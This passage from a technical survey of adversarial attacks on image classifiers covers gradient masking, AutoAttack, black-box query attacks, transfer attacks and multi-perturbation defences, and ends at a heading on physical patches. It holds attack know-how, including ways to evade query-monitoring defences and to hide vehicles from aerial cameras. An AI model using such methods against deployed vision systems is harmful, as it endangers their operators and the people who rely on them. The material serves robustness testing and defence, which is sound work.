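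- *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly alter each input. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, so that the gradient passes through a very long chain of multiplications and shrinks to nothing or blows up.

They introduced BPDA for shattered gradients, the differentiable stand-in that would have let Amelia attack through her JPEG compression. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For long chains, she rewrites the search in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

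Athalye and colleagues then tried these remedies on the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defenders had chosen. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when measured without any adversarial training that their developers had added, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

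Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs is perhaps the most useful part of their work for a tester. Most of the signs follow from the ordering argument, that an attack with more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. So something is wrong if a single gradient step beats many steps, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if a much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or if an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. It is also suspicious if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not catch every case.

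### The dispute over Sabre

Six years after these signs were described, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of their results could not be right. Accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. One of their models had 92.66% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image plain grey.

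Carlini then broke four successive releases of the code, each time with a tiny edit:

| Release | What misled the attack | Carlini's edit | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a BPDA stand-in replaced a gradient that already worked | removed the stand-in | 0% |
| Second | a "differentiable" rounding step whose slope has the wrong sign almost everywhere | added a stand-in | 0% |
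| Third | rounding to eight levels, with no gradient at all | skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100%, for reasons Carlini did not establish | reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The first row is a warning for anyone who treats BPDA as a cure-all. An identity stand-in rescues an attack when the true gradient is useless, and spoils it when the true gradient is good. (The second result is for a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini trained with the published code, because the defenders had not released theirs. On handwritten digits, where that release turned each pixel fully black or white, the attack succeeded on 21% of images. Earlier work had measured 13% for the black-and-white step without the rest of Sabre.)

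Carlini prints in full the defenders' reply to the criticisms of their evaluation. The defenders said that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could explain why attacked samples did better than clean ones. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several attacks for each sample, and they considered attacks designed against Sabre to be future work. They accepted the theoretical argument about the budget of 0.5, but said it did not guarantee that any attack would find such a perturbation. They also said that their threat model covered only gradient-based white-box attacks and so excluded gradient-free ones.

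Carlini answered two of these points. "Adaptive attack" is the field's established term for an attack adapted to the details of the defence, and the Sabre paper never defined it differently. On the threat model, any attacker who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss.

Carlini's argument is stronger. A threat model can limit an attacker's capabilities, but it makes little sense to limit her to the less effective ways of using them. The reply about the budget of 0.5 fails because an attacker can use that budget to turn every pixel mid-grey, without searching for a perturbation. All images then become identical, and a classifier that always gives the same image the same label can't be right about 92% of them. The defenders also acknowledged that the first edit reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%, so the code they had published was not robust, regardless of the dispute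 over definitions.

### AutoAttack and its gradient-free member

The attack that the defenders called adaptive resembles AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that testers could run a strong evaluation without tuning anything. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein propose it as the minimal test for a new defence and say testers should add attacks designed against that defence.

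The first component is Auto-PGD, or APGD. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, which are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. It also does this if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.

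The second component is APGD with a different loss, which the inflated scores of the earlier example cannot flatten. Write z for the model's raw scores, y for the correct class and z₁, z₂, z₃ for the three highest scores in order. The loss is

−(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃).

For an image with scores of 10 (correct), 8 and 2, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator grow equally. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. Changing the loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, APGD left 89.48% accuracy with the usual loss and 0% with this loss.

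The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, rather than the largest loss within the budget. It uses gradients of the class scores, which are often still usable when the gradient of the loss has vanished.

The fourth, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a random search that needs only the model's scores. The L-infinity version starts by shifting the pixel values in each one-pixel-wide vertical stripe of the image up or down by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts all the pixels in it up or down by the full budget (separately for red, green and blue), and queries the model. If the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

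Square changes suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters, because a square completely fills more of those filters than any other shape of the same area. On a standard ImageNet classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it altered the same number of pixels scattered at random. On another network, the median was one query, so the stripes the attack starts with were enough to fool the model on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

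Square Attack is usually weaker than the gradient attacks. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the first AutoAttack study, it left 66.63% accuracy, compared with 59.53% for all four attacks together. It is useful in the ensemble because it is stronger than the gradient attacks on some models. A classifier defended with k-Winners-Take-All had 79.28% accuracy on clean images and a reported 52.4% under attack. FAB caused no additional errors on this classifier, while the best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

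A tester who has the model's parameters can still run a black-box attack to check whether the white-box attacks worked properly. Used this way, the black-box test doesn't model a weaker attacker. Defenders who skip it because their real adversary will have full access, as the Sabre team did, misunderstand its purpose.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended models without random components. In all but one case, it found lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

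Some black-box attacks are poor checks of a model's robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier, trained to resist L-infinity noise, with L2 changes of up to 2.5. The classifier's accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 random restarts, because it masks its gradients in this setting, and 2.4% under the black-box Square Attack. But accuracy was 94.9% under SignHunter, another black-box attack, because SignHunter searches only a small part of the allowed L2 changes. Masked gradients can also defeat attacks that estimate gradients from queries, so random search or an attack that uses only the predicted labels is a safer choice.

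When the check finds nothing, that is mild evidence that the gradients are not masked. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies a low-compute form of adversarial training, reports 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and notes that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed. It calls this "consistent with" an absence of masking, which seems about right. Testers can also automate the search for masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate starts at 64%.

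### Where the standings are now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Because a developer could tune a defence to AutoAttack, the leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 3% of the range from black to white), the leading model has 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. The adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, from 2018, ranks 79th with 44.04% under attack, and an ordinary classifier ranks last with 0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leader has 42.66% under attack.

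Three entries on the CIFAR-10 list illustrate how a standard test can miss something:

| Defence and rank | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, 2nd | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE, 16th | 71.28% | 64.20% | a transfer attack from the model it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 94th | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack |

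Two of these corrections came from black-box methods. The neural ODE case is the more striking, because all four attacks in AutoAttack, including Square Attack, missed adversarial examples that the attackers could compute on a related network and reuse against the neural ODE.

Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack figures in *VanillaBench* and so names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. He surveyed 186 models from the leaderboard to find out how much robustness reduces accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on clean images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and was tested with half the perturbation budget, 30 defended models averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack.

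### What a query is worth

An attacker who really has no parameters faces a different problem, and its difficulty depends on the answers she gets. Suppose the target returns scores, from which she can compute the loss L. She can estimate the gradient one value at a time by moving that value slightly up and slightly down:

[L(x + h·e) − L(x − h·e)] / 2h,

where e picks out a single value and h is a small step. For the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the full estimate takes 301,056 queries. That is about twice as many as the one-sided method used on the toy model, which is less accurate when the loss curves. Either way, she has paid for a single gradient, and 100 steps of PGD would take some 30 million queries.

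Attackers therefore move all the values at once in a random direction, rather than one at a time, then measure how much the loss changes and weight the direction by that change. The average of many weighted directions points, in expectation, along the gradient. HEART includes an attack of this kind that samples 20 directions by default. If each direction needs two queries, a step uses 40 queries instead of 301,056.

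A gradient estimated from 20 random directions in 150,528 dimensions is very rough. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The attack still makes progress because the small agreement recurs at each step, while the errors point in different directions and partly cancel. Square Attack instead saves queries by trying only changes that a convolutional network is likely to be sensitive to.

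### HopSkipJump, step by step

Many systems return only a label. A small change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so an attacker cannot use it to measure a change in the loss. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, avoids this problem by working at the boundary between two labels, where a small change can alter the label.

1. It finds any image that the model mislabels, usually random noise. HEART's version allows up to 100 tries.
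2. It moves from that image towards the original by repeated halving, and keeps the closest point that the model still mislabels. This point lies almost on the boundary.
3. It makes many copies of the boundary image, each with a little random noise, and asks for their labels. It adds up the noise from the copies that the model mislabels and subtracts the noise from the others. The result points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
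4. It takes a step in that direction, shortening the step if the model's label becomes correct again, and returns to the second stage.

Suppose the attack on the toy picture of a truck, (0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6), starts from the random picture (0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8), which the model labels a car. The model also labels the point halfway between them a car, but it labels the point a quarter of the way from the truck a truck. Further halving finds the boundary about 35% of the way from the truck, where the change to the original has an L2 size of 0.277. If the attack estimates the direction perfectly, one step followed by another search along the line reduces that to 0.201. Further rounds approach 0.183, the smallest L2 change that can alter this label. That change is almost exactly the one in the second row of the first table, which an attacker with full access could have calculated directly from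 the weights.

With real images, the third stage takes most of the queries. By default, HEART uses 100 noisy copies in the first round. The number grows with the square root of the round number, reaching about 700 in the fiftieth and last round. This adds up to about 24,000 queries for one image, not counting the queries that locate the boundary.

### Four questions hidden in "black-box"

Square Attack needs scores and HopSkipJump needs labels, yet both go into the same column of the grid, along with transfer attacks that send no queries at all. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four properties of the threat model:

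- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- what the target returns: a label, the scores of the top k classes, or all the scores;
- how closely the attacker's own data match the target's training data;
- whether those data are sufficient to train a useful model.

(RAND researchers also divided attacker knowledge more finely, into five levels, in an experiment with printed patterns meant to hide vehicles.)

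The four properties yield 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's. The researchers nevertheless consider this the most likely situation in practice, because anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet.

Only one attack had been designed for the top-k setting, although commercial services often return just a few scores. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to the hardest form of this setting, where the attacker sees only the top class's score and wants a particular wrong label. Their version clearly beat the existing top-k attack, but SignFlip, which uses only labels, did better than both over most of the range up to 100,000 queries.

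As with gradient masking, an attack with less access does better here than one with more, this time within the black-box class. A top-k attacker can ignore the score and run SignFlip, so she can't be weaker than a label-only attacker. The result therefore reflects a shortage of good top-k attacks, and does not show that publishing the top score is safer than publishing none. Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at 20% success within 10,000 queries, and attacks with all the scores at nearly 100%.

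### Transfer attacks and hybrids

An adversarial example made for a transfer attack can overfit the surrogate model. Most refinements to these attacks try to reduce overfitting by smoothing the gradient over successive steps, varying the image during the attack as one would vary training data, or using several surrogates at once.

An attacker who relies on surrogate models can't tell from them when to stop. In tests by Suya and colleagues, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded on the surrogates almost at once, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. One attack succeeded less than 20% of the time within the customary limit of 40 steps, but nearly 80% of the time with more. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving. A tester who runs transfer attacks for a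 small, fixed number of steps may therefore understate the risk, and even a long run against a robust target needs checking along the way.

Attacks work best when they combine queries with surrogate models. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks, with the same four surrogates available to each. Square Attack, which did not use them, took 2,317 queries on average. A published method that used their gradients to guide its search took 1,242. The third attack computed adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack on those that failed. It averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image. This average probably combines many images on which the attack succeeds at the first try and a few that need a long search.

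### Defences that limit access

Adversarial training changes the model. An operator can also leave the model as it is and make access harder, by limiting queries, watching for suspicious ones, returning less detail or hiding the weights. What a limit achieves depends heavily on the attack:

| Attack | What it needs from the target | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| One full two-sided gradient estimate (224 by 224 pixels) | all scores | 301,056 |
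| HopSkipJump with HEART's defaults | labels | about 24,000 |
| Square Attack | all scores | 2,317 |
| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | all scores | 117 |
| Transfer alone | nothing | none before the attempt |

Only the two Square Attack rows come from the same experiment, so the other rows are rough, order-of-magnitude figures. If a service allowed 100 queries a day, HopSkipJump would take eight months per image, Square Attack about three weeks and the hybrid two days. The limit would not affect the transfer attack. Rate limits and fees most hinder the attacks that need many queries, and they are less effective against an attacker with many accounts.

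Detection relies on the pattern of queries. Ordinary users send different pictures, whereas the searches described above submit hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture. An operator can store a compact fingerprint of each recent input and raise an alarm when too many new ones are close together. An attacker who knows this can spread the queries over several accounts, or make each query differ more from the last and accept a slower search, so a fair test of the defence has to include such an attacker. The hybrid attack is much harder to detect this way because for many images it may need only one query.

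An attacker who cannot see a model's weights may still be able to query it without limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. She can query the model as often as she likes, with no operator watching. With enough queries, she can also train a copy of the model and use it as a surrogate. One recent method needed at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model, but she needs to make the copy only once and can use it for every later image.

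None of these measures removes the risk of transfer, which is hard to quantify. This risk also matters for commercial cars, whose makers do not publish their models. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that complete testing is infeasible because nobody can map all the adversarial examples that a target shares with every possible surrogate. They propose deliberately choosing a few surrogates, some similar to the target and some not. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks respond internally to the same images and gives a score from 0 to 1. They suggest using at least one surrogate that scores above roughly 0.55 and one that scores below roughly 0.35.

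The proposal is sensible, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments with it. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, so a surrogate above 0.55 may be hard to find among public models. Cox and Bunzel also describe transferability as generally high, but this view is based largely on favourable conditions. In the most heavily studied setting, the surrogate's training data closely match the target's, and Suya and colleagues cite work in which success dropped considerably without that match.

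A developer who tests her own system can more easily find a close surrogate because she knows what she built the system from. The attack that lowered the score of the neural ODE defence on RobustBench by seven points used the defence's underlying network as a surrogate. If a company adapts a public model and keeps only the adapted weights secret, an attacker can still download the original model, so it is the first surrogate to try.

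## Defences trained on one kind of perturbation and tested on others

An attacker with full access to a model may still be limited in the changes she can make to its input. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best against white-box attacks, assumes such a limit. The developer picks a kind of perturbation and a maximum size, attacks the model within those limits throughout training, and teaches it to label the altered images correctly.

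### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training swaps each image for its worst version in an allowed set A:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over d in A of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD on each batch of images. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), using ten steps increases the computation needed for training about tenfold.

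Correct answers outside A have no effect on the formula's value. For example, two simple classifiers could be applied to the four-pixel picture of a truck, (0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6). Model P outputs "truck" if the first pixel is above 0.55, and model Q does so if the four pixels add up to more than 1.65. On this picture, P tolerates a change of up to 0.25 per pixel, while Q, whose sum is 2.5, tolerates only about 0.21. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.23 would therefore favour P. But a one-pixel patch that blackens the first pixel fools P, while no one-pixel patch fools Q, because blackening even the brightest pixel leaves a sum of 1.7.

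### Norm budgets and patches on one small image

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Here is how five changes to such an image measure up:

| Change | Values changed | L2 size | L-infinity size | Within L-infinity 8/255? | Within L2 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 on every value | 3,072 | 0.43 | 0.008 | yes | yes |
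| 8/255 on every value | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 | yes | no |
| 0.5 on a single value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| red raised by 0.1 everywhere | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 5 by 5 patch, black to white | 75 | 8.66 | 1 | no | no |

Neither budget contains the other. A change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 size of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A single value changed by 0.5 just fits the L2 budget and is 16 times too large for the L-infinity one. The patch covers only 2.4% of the pixels, but its L2 size of √75, or 8.66, is 17 times the budget. (It reaches that size only where the original pixels were fully black or white. On mid-grey pixels it reaches at most half.)

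A developer could enlarge the L2 budget to 8.66 to include the patch, but that budget would also allow a change of 40/255 to every value at once. Models do not learn well under such large budgets. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained a traffic sign classifier with an L-infinity budget of 32/255, and it mislabelled more than 90% of unaltered signs.

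### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well training against one type of perturbation protects against others. They used 100 classes of ImageNet and five types of perturbation. Three were bounded in L-infinity, L2 and L1. The fourth bounded the change in the frequency coefficients that JPEG stores, rather than in the pixels. The fifth, elastic deformation, moved pixels along a smooth field, like stretching a picture printed on rubber. They used six or seven strengths of each type, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained networks against each attack and tested every network against all 32, with more attack steps than in training.

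Training against elastic deformations of strength 4 or more generally raised accuracy against deformations of that strength and lowered it against all the other perturbation types. This held across the whole range of strengths, so an unlucky choice of budget cannot explain it. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their attack found the worst deformations, so the gain may be smaller than it looks, but that uncertainty does not affect the losses against other types.

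They also found that L2 training was slightly worse than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, and better against all the others. The largest L2 budget, 4,800 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, comes to about 12 levels per value if spread evenly, which is similar to the largest L-infinity budget of 16. A developer who doesn't know which attacks to expect might therefore do better to train on L2, although L-infinity is more popular.

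*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a geometric reason for conflicts of this kind. The gradient g describes how a model's loss responds to small changes in its input. The model must respond by at least C to u, the direction that really separates one class from another, so g · u ≥ C. Robustness to small L2 noise requires a short g, while robustness to colour changes requires a g at right angles to every colour direction.

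In a two-dimensional example, let colour lie along the horizontal axis, with u = (3, 4) and C = 1. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2. If the model must also be insensitive to colour, the shortest is (0, 0.25), with length 0.25, which makes the model 25% more sensitive to noise. Conversely, the model that is best against noise still reacts to colour, because its gradient has a horizontal component of 0.12. The conflict disappears if u has no colour component. The argument covers only small changes and the best achievable model, and a real network may be far enough from that optimum to improve against both noise and colour changes.

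The conflict can be severe in practice. Xie and colleagues trained several defences on norm-bounded and colour attacks together, using CIFAR-100. RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under an L-infinity attack, as much as a model trained on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under a colour attack. MNG had 4.7% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 30.3% under the colour attack. Their own defence predicts the kind of attack from the frequencies in the image and routes the image to a specialised part of the network. It reached 13.6% and 37.4%, the best balance of the three, but its L-infinity accuracy was still only about half that of the model trained on that attack alone. It also learns its routes from a list of known attacks, so no part of the network would be specialised for a new kind.

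### Nine types at twenty strengths

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built a leaderboard, *MultiRobustBench*, by testing 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 2,880 evaluations in all. The types were changes limited by each of the three norms, colour shifts, two ways of displacing pixels, two kinds of change to JPEG's wave strengths, and changes limited by a learned measure of how different two images look to people. No model had been trained on all nine types, so each was tested on at least one type it had not been trained on.

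Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attack types because some attacks are harder to resist. Dai and colleagues therefore calculate a competitiveness ratio, dividing a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a small network trained on exactly that attack, and multiplying by 100. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the specialist has 60%. Another measure, the stability constant, is used to detect sudden drops in accuracy. It is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty between an attack used in training and others of nearly the same difficulty.

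The best average ratio was 67.76 and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Because a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3% on some attack. Guessing gets 10% on this ten-class task, so all 16 models did worse than guessing on their worst attack.

Training on more norms does not clearly solve the problem. The leader was trained on three norms with extra data. The second-ranked model, which scored 65.44, was trained on L2 alone with a million synthetic images, and its stability constant was only a quarter of the leader's. It beat a model trained on all three norms without extra data, which scored 63.54. The extra images complicate the comparison, but the result suggests that data can matter as much as the range of perturbation types used in training. In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues found that synthetic images raised the average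 ratio but barely changed the worst case. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, solely because of elastic deformation. Attacks that displace pixels were the hardest overall, and the best score against elastic deformation was 38.48.

Changing the norm of the perturbation can lower a model's accuracy even without a deformation. *Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average than under L-infinity alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm, which was consistently L1 for models trained on L-infinity.

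### Training on rectangles

Patches and stickers are even further from the usual perturbation budgets, and a physical attacker is likely to use them. Wu and colleagues tested whether standard defences help against them, using spectacle frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. The attacker knew the model and could choose any pattern for the frames or stickers, which the researchers added digitally to the images.

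One defence was randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. On faces, the most heavily smoothed version kept 83% accuracy under L2 changes of size 3, compared with 3% for an undefended network. Against the frames, which covered 6.5% of the pixels, no smoothed version kept more than 20% accuracy, even when the attack was fairly weak. Adversarial training with PGD kept less than 40% against strong frame attacks and less than 50% against strong sticker attacks. Smoothing did better on the stop signs, at slightly above 60%, but there were only 40 signs, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

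The defences had failed because they were trained on the wrong kind of perturbation, so Wu and colleagues replaced the set A with one in which the attacker places a single rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with a strong pattern. Running PGD at every position would take too long, so the search first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, finds where it does the most damage, and runs PGD only there. A faster version tries only a few positions where the gradient is large.

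Adversarial training on these rectangles gave more than 90% accuracy against the stop sign stickers, or about 85% with the faster search. Accuracy on unaltered signs of all kinds fell moderately, from 98.7% for the original network to about 95%. On faces, the trained model was far more robust to the frames than the standard defences, and it also withstood patches covering 20% of the image.

Spectacle frames are not rectangles, so the defence does transfer to a new shape, though both perturbations are strong and local. Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks, because a real sticker must also survive printing and changes of viewpoint. That reasoning holds for the sticker, but glare and odd angles in real camera images can also cause errors without an attacker. Because A no longer contains faint noise over the whole image, there is no reason to expect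 the defence to give much protection against such noise.

### A guarantee against one patch

Training on rectangles gives evidence of robustness, but a better-designed patch might still succeed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead offers a proof of robustness. Its defence works with any classifier and uses square masks to blank out parts of the image.

For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image, the defence uses masks of 9 by 9 pixels, placed about every five pixels. Six fit along each side, which makes 36. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The defence then proceeds like this:

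1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn on top of it. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no dissenting mask passes this check, it returns the majority label.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks (666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself), no patch of that size can succeed. At least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so a unanimous answer must be correct. A dissenting mask with a wrong label fails the check, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is a dissenter and passes the check, so the defence returns its label.

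The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so the guarantee for certified images holds at every level of attacker access. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, they certified 89.1% against a patch covering 2.4%.

The guarantee depends on the shape, size and number of patches that the developer assumed. When Xiang and colleagues extended the masks to cover any rectangle of up to 1% of an ImageNet picture, certified accuracy fell to 49.8%, from 68.2% for squares alone. Certified accuracy was 45.8% with masks for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of the same total area. The guarantee doesn't hold if a patch is larger than the developer assumed. It also doesn't hold if there is faint noise outside the patch, because the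 proof requires every unmasked pixel to be original. Checking the certificate requires the true label, so an operator can't check it for a new image, and the percentages only estimate how many future images are safe.

A good result on one task also may not carry over to another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same defence to German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of them. One mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, so that a 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign. Training on images with pairs of masks raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

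(Higher certified figures exist, and they need care. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% on ImageNet for the 2% patch with a single round of masks. Exactly six masks hide any given patch, and the defence returns a label that gets exactly six votes, or failing that the majority label. But if one more mask happens to give the correct label, it has seven votes, and a wrong majority wins. Their theorems concern how well the masks cover the patch, and do not seem to rule this out.)

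### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly reports union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack on a list, which is stricter than average accuracy. Three attacks that each leave 60% accuracy can leave a union accuracy between 0% and 60%, depending on how often they succeed on the same images. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image to one of several expert networks, reports a union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the best rival methods in its comparison. These gains are small and the accuracies are low, even though the developers knew all three norms beforehand.

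Purification defences use a generative model to try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, so they don't need a list of attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 65.11% on CIFAR-10 under L1 changes of up to 12 and 73.57% under L2 changes of up to 1, both unseen types for this defence. These figures are high, but purifiers often involve random steps or long chains of computation, which are common causes of gradient masking, so a tester should rerun the attacks through the purifier before relying on the figures.

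*A Guide to Robust Generalization* provides the most encouraging evidence on transfer. It covers 1,440 ways of fine-tuning a pretrained network on small datasets, always with L-infinity noise of 4/255, and tests the results on L1, L2 and everyday corruptions such as blur and snow. On two of the six datasets, the best model had more than 80% accuracy under every perturbation type. Model rankings under different types had an average rank correlation of 0.795 in absolute value, so a developer who picks the best model under one of these types will often pick a good one for the others. But the tests did not include patches, colour attacks or adversarial deformations, which defeated the earlier defences.

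### Choosing which types to test

Levels of attacker access can be ranked, because an attacker with more access can ignore the extra. Perturbation types cannot be ranked this way, as the table of norms and patches shows, and a model trained to resist one type may do worse on another than a model without that training. The list of types is also open-ended, since anyone can add one by describing a new kind of change, such as a beam of light or a pattern of rust. Budgets can be ranked within a type, but Hou and Liu (2026) note in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* that robust models often overfit to the budget used in training.

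A tester can still choose a sensible sample of perturbations, starting with changes that an attacker of this system could make, such as stickers if the input comes from a camera. After that, variety matters more than number. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses a suite of 21 attacks, but many testers will get most of the benefit from five: L-infinity noise, L1 noise, a patch, an elastic deformation and a colour shift. The five include L1 noise because it exposes a weakness in models trained on L-infinity noise, and elastic deformation because defences have done so badly against it. Comparing the frequency profiles of attacks is a rough way to find duplicates. Xie and colleagues found that norm-bounded noise sits mostly in the fine detail of an image and colour shifts in its broad areas, so a new attack with the same frequency profile as an old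 one may add little.

Each type of attack needs to be tested at several strengths, and Kang and colleagues give a rule for choosing them. At the weakest setting, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary model. The strongest setting should either substantially reduce the accuracy of a model trained against the attack or alter the image enough to confuse people. When they deliberately broke this rule, L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

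The developer should also keep at least one perturbation type out of training, because accuracy on familiar types is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. The report should give the accuracy for each type separately, along with the union, because an average would have hidden the worst results in MultiRobustBench.

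## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial cameras

Most of the patches described so far existed only as digital images. Wu and colleagues pasted their stickers into photographs of stop signs, and nobody printed the coloured circle in HEART's drone tutorial. Someone who wants to hide a vehicle from an aircraft has to print the pattern and attach it to the vehicle, and sun, dust and distance change how it looks. But the attacker doesn't need access to the aircraft's computers, which is why *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) treats physical attacks as more worrying than digital ones.

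### What printing and distance do to a pattern

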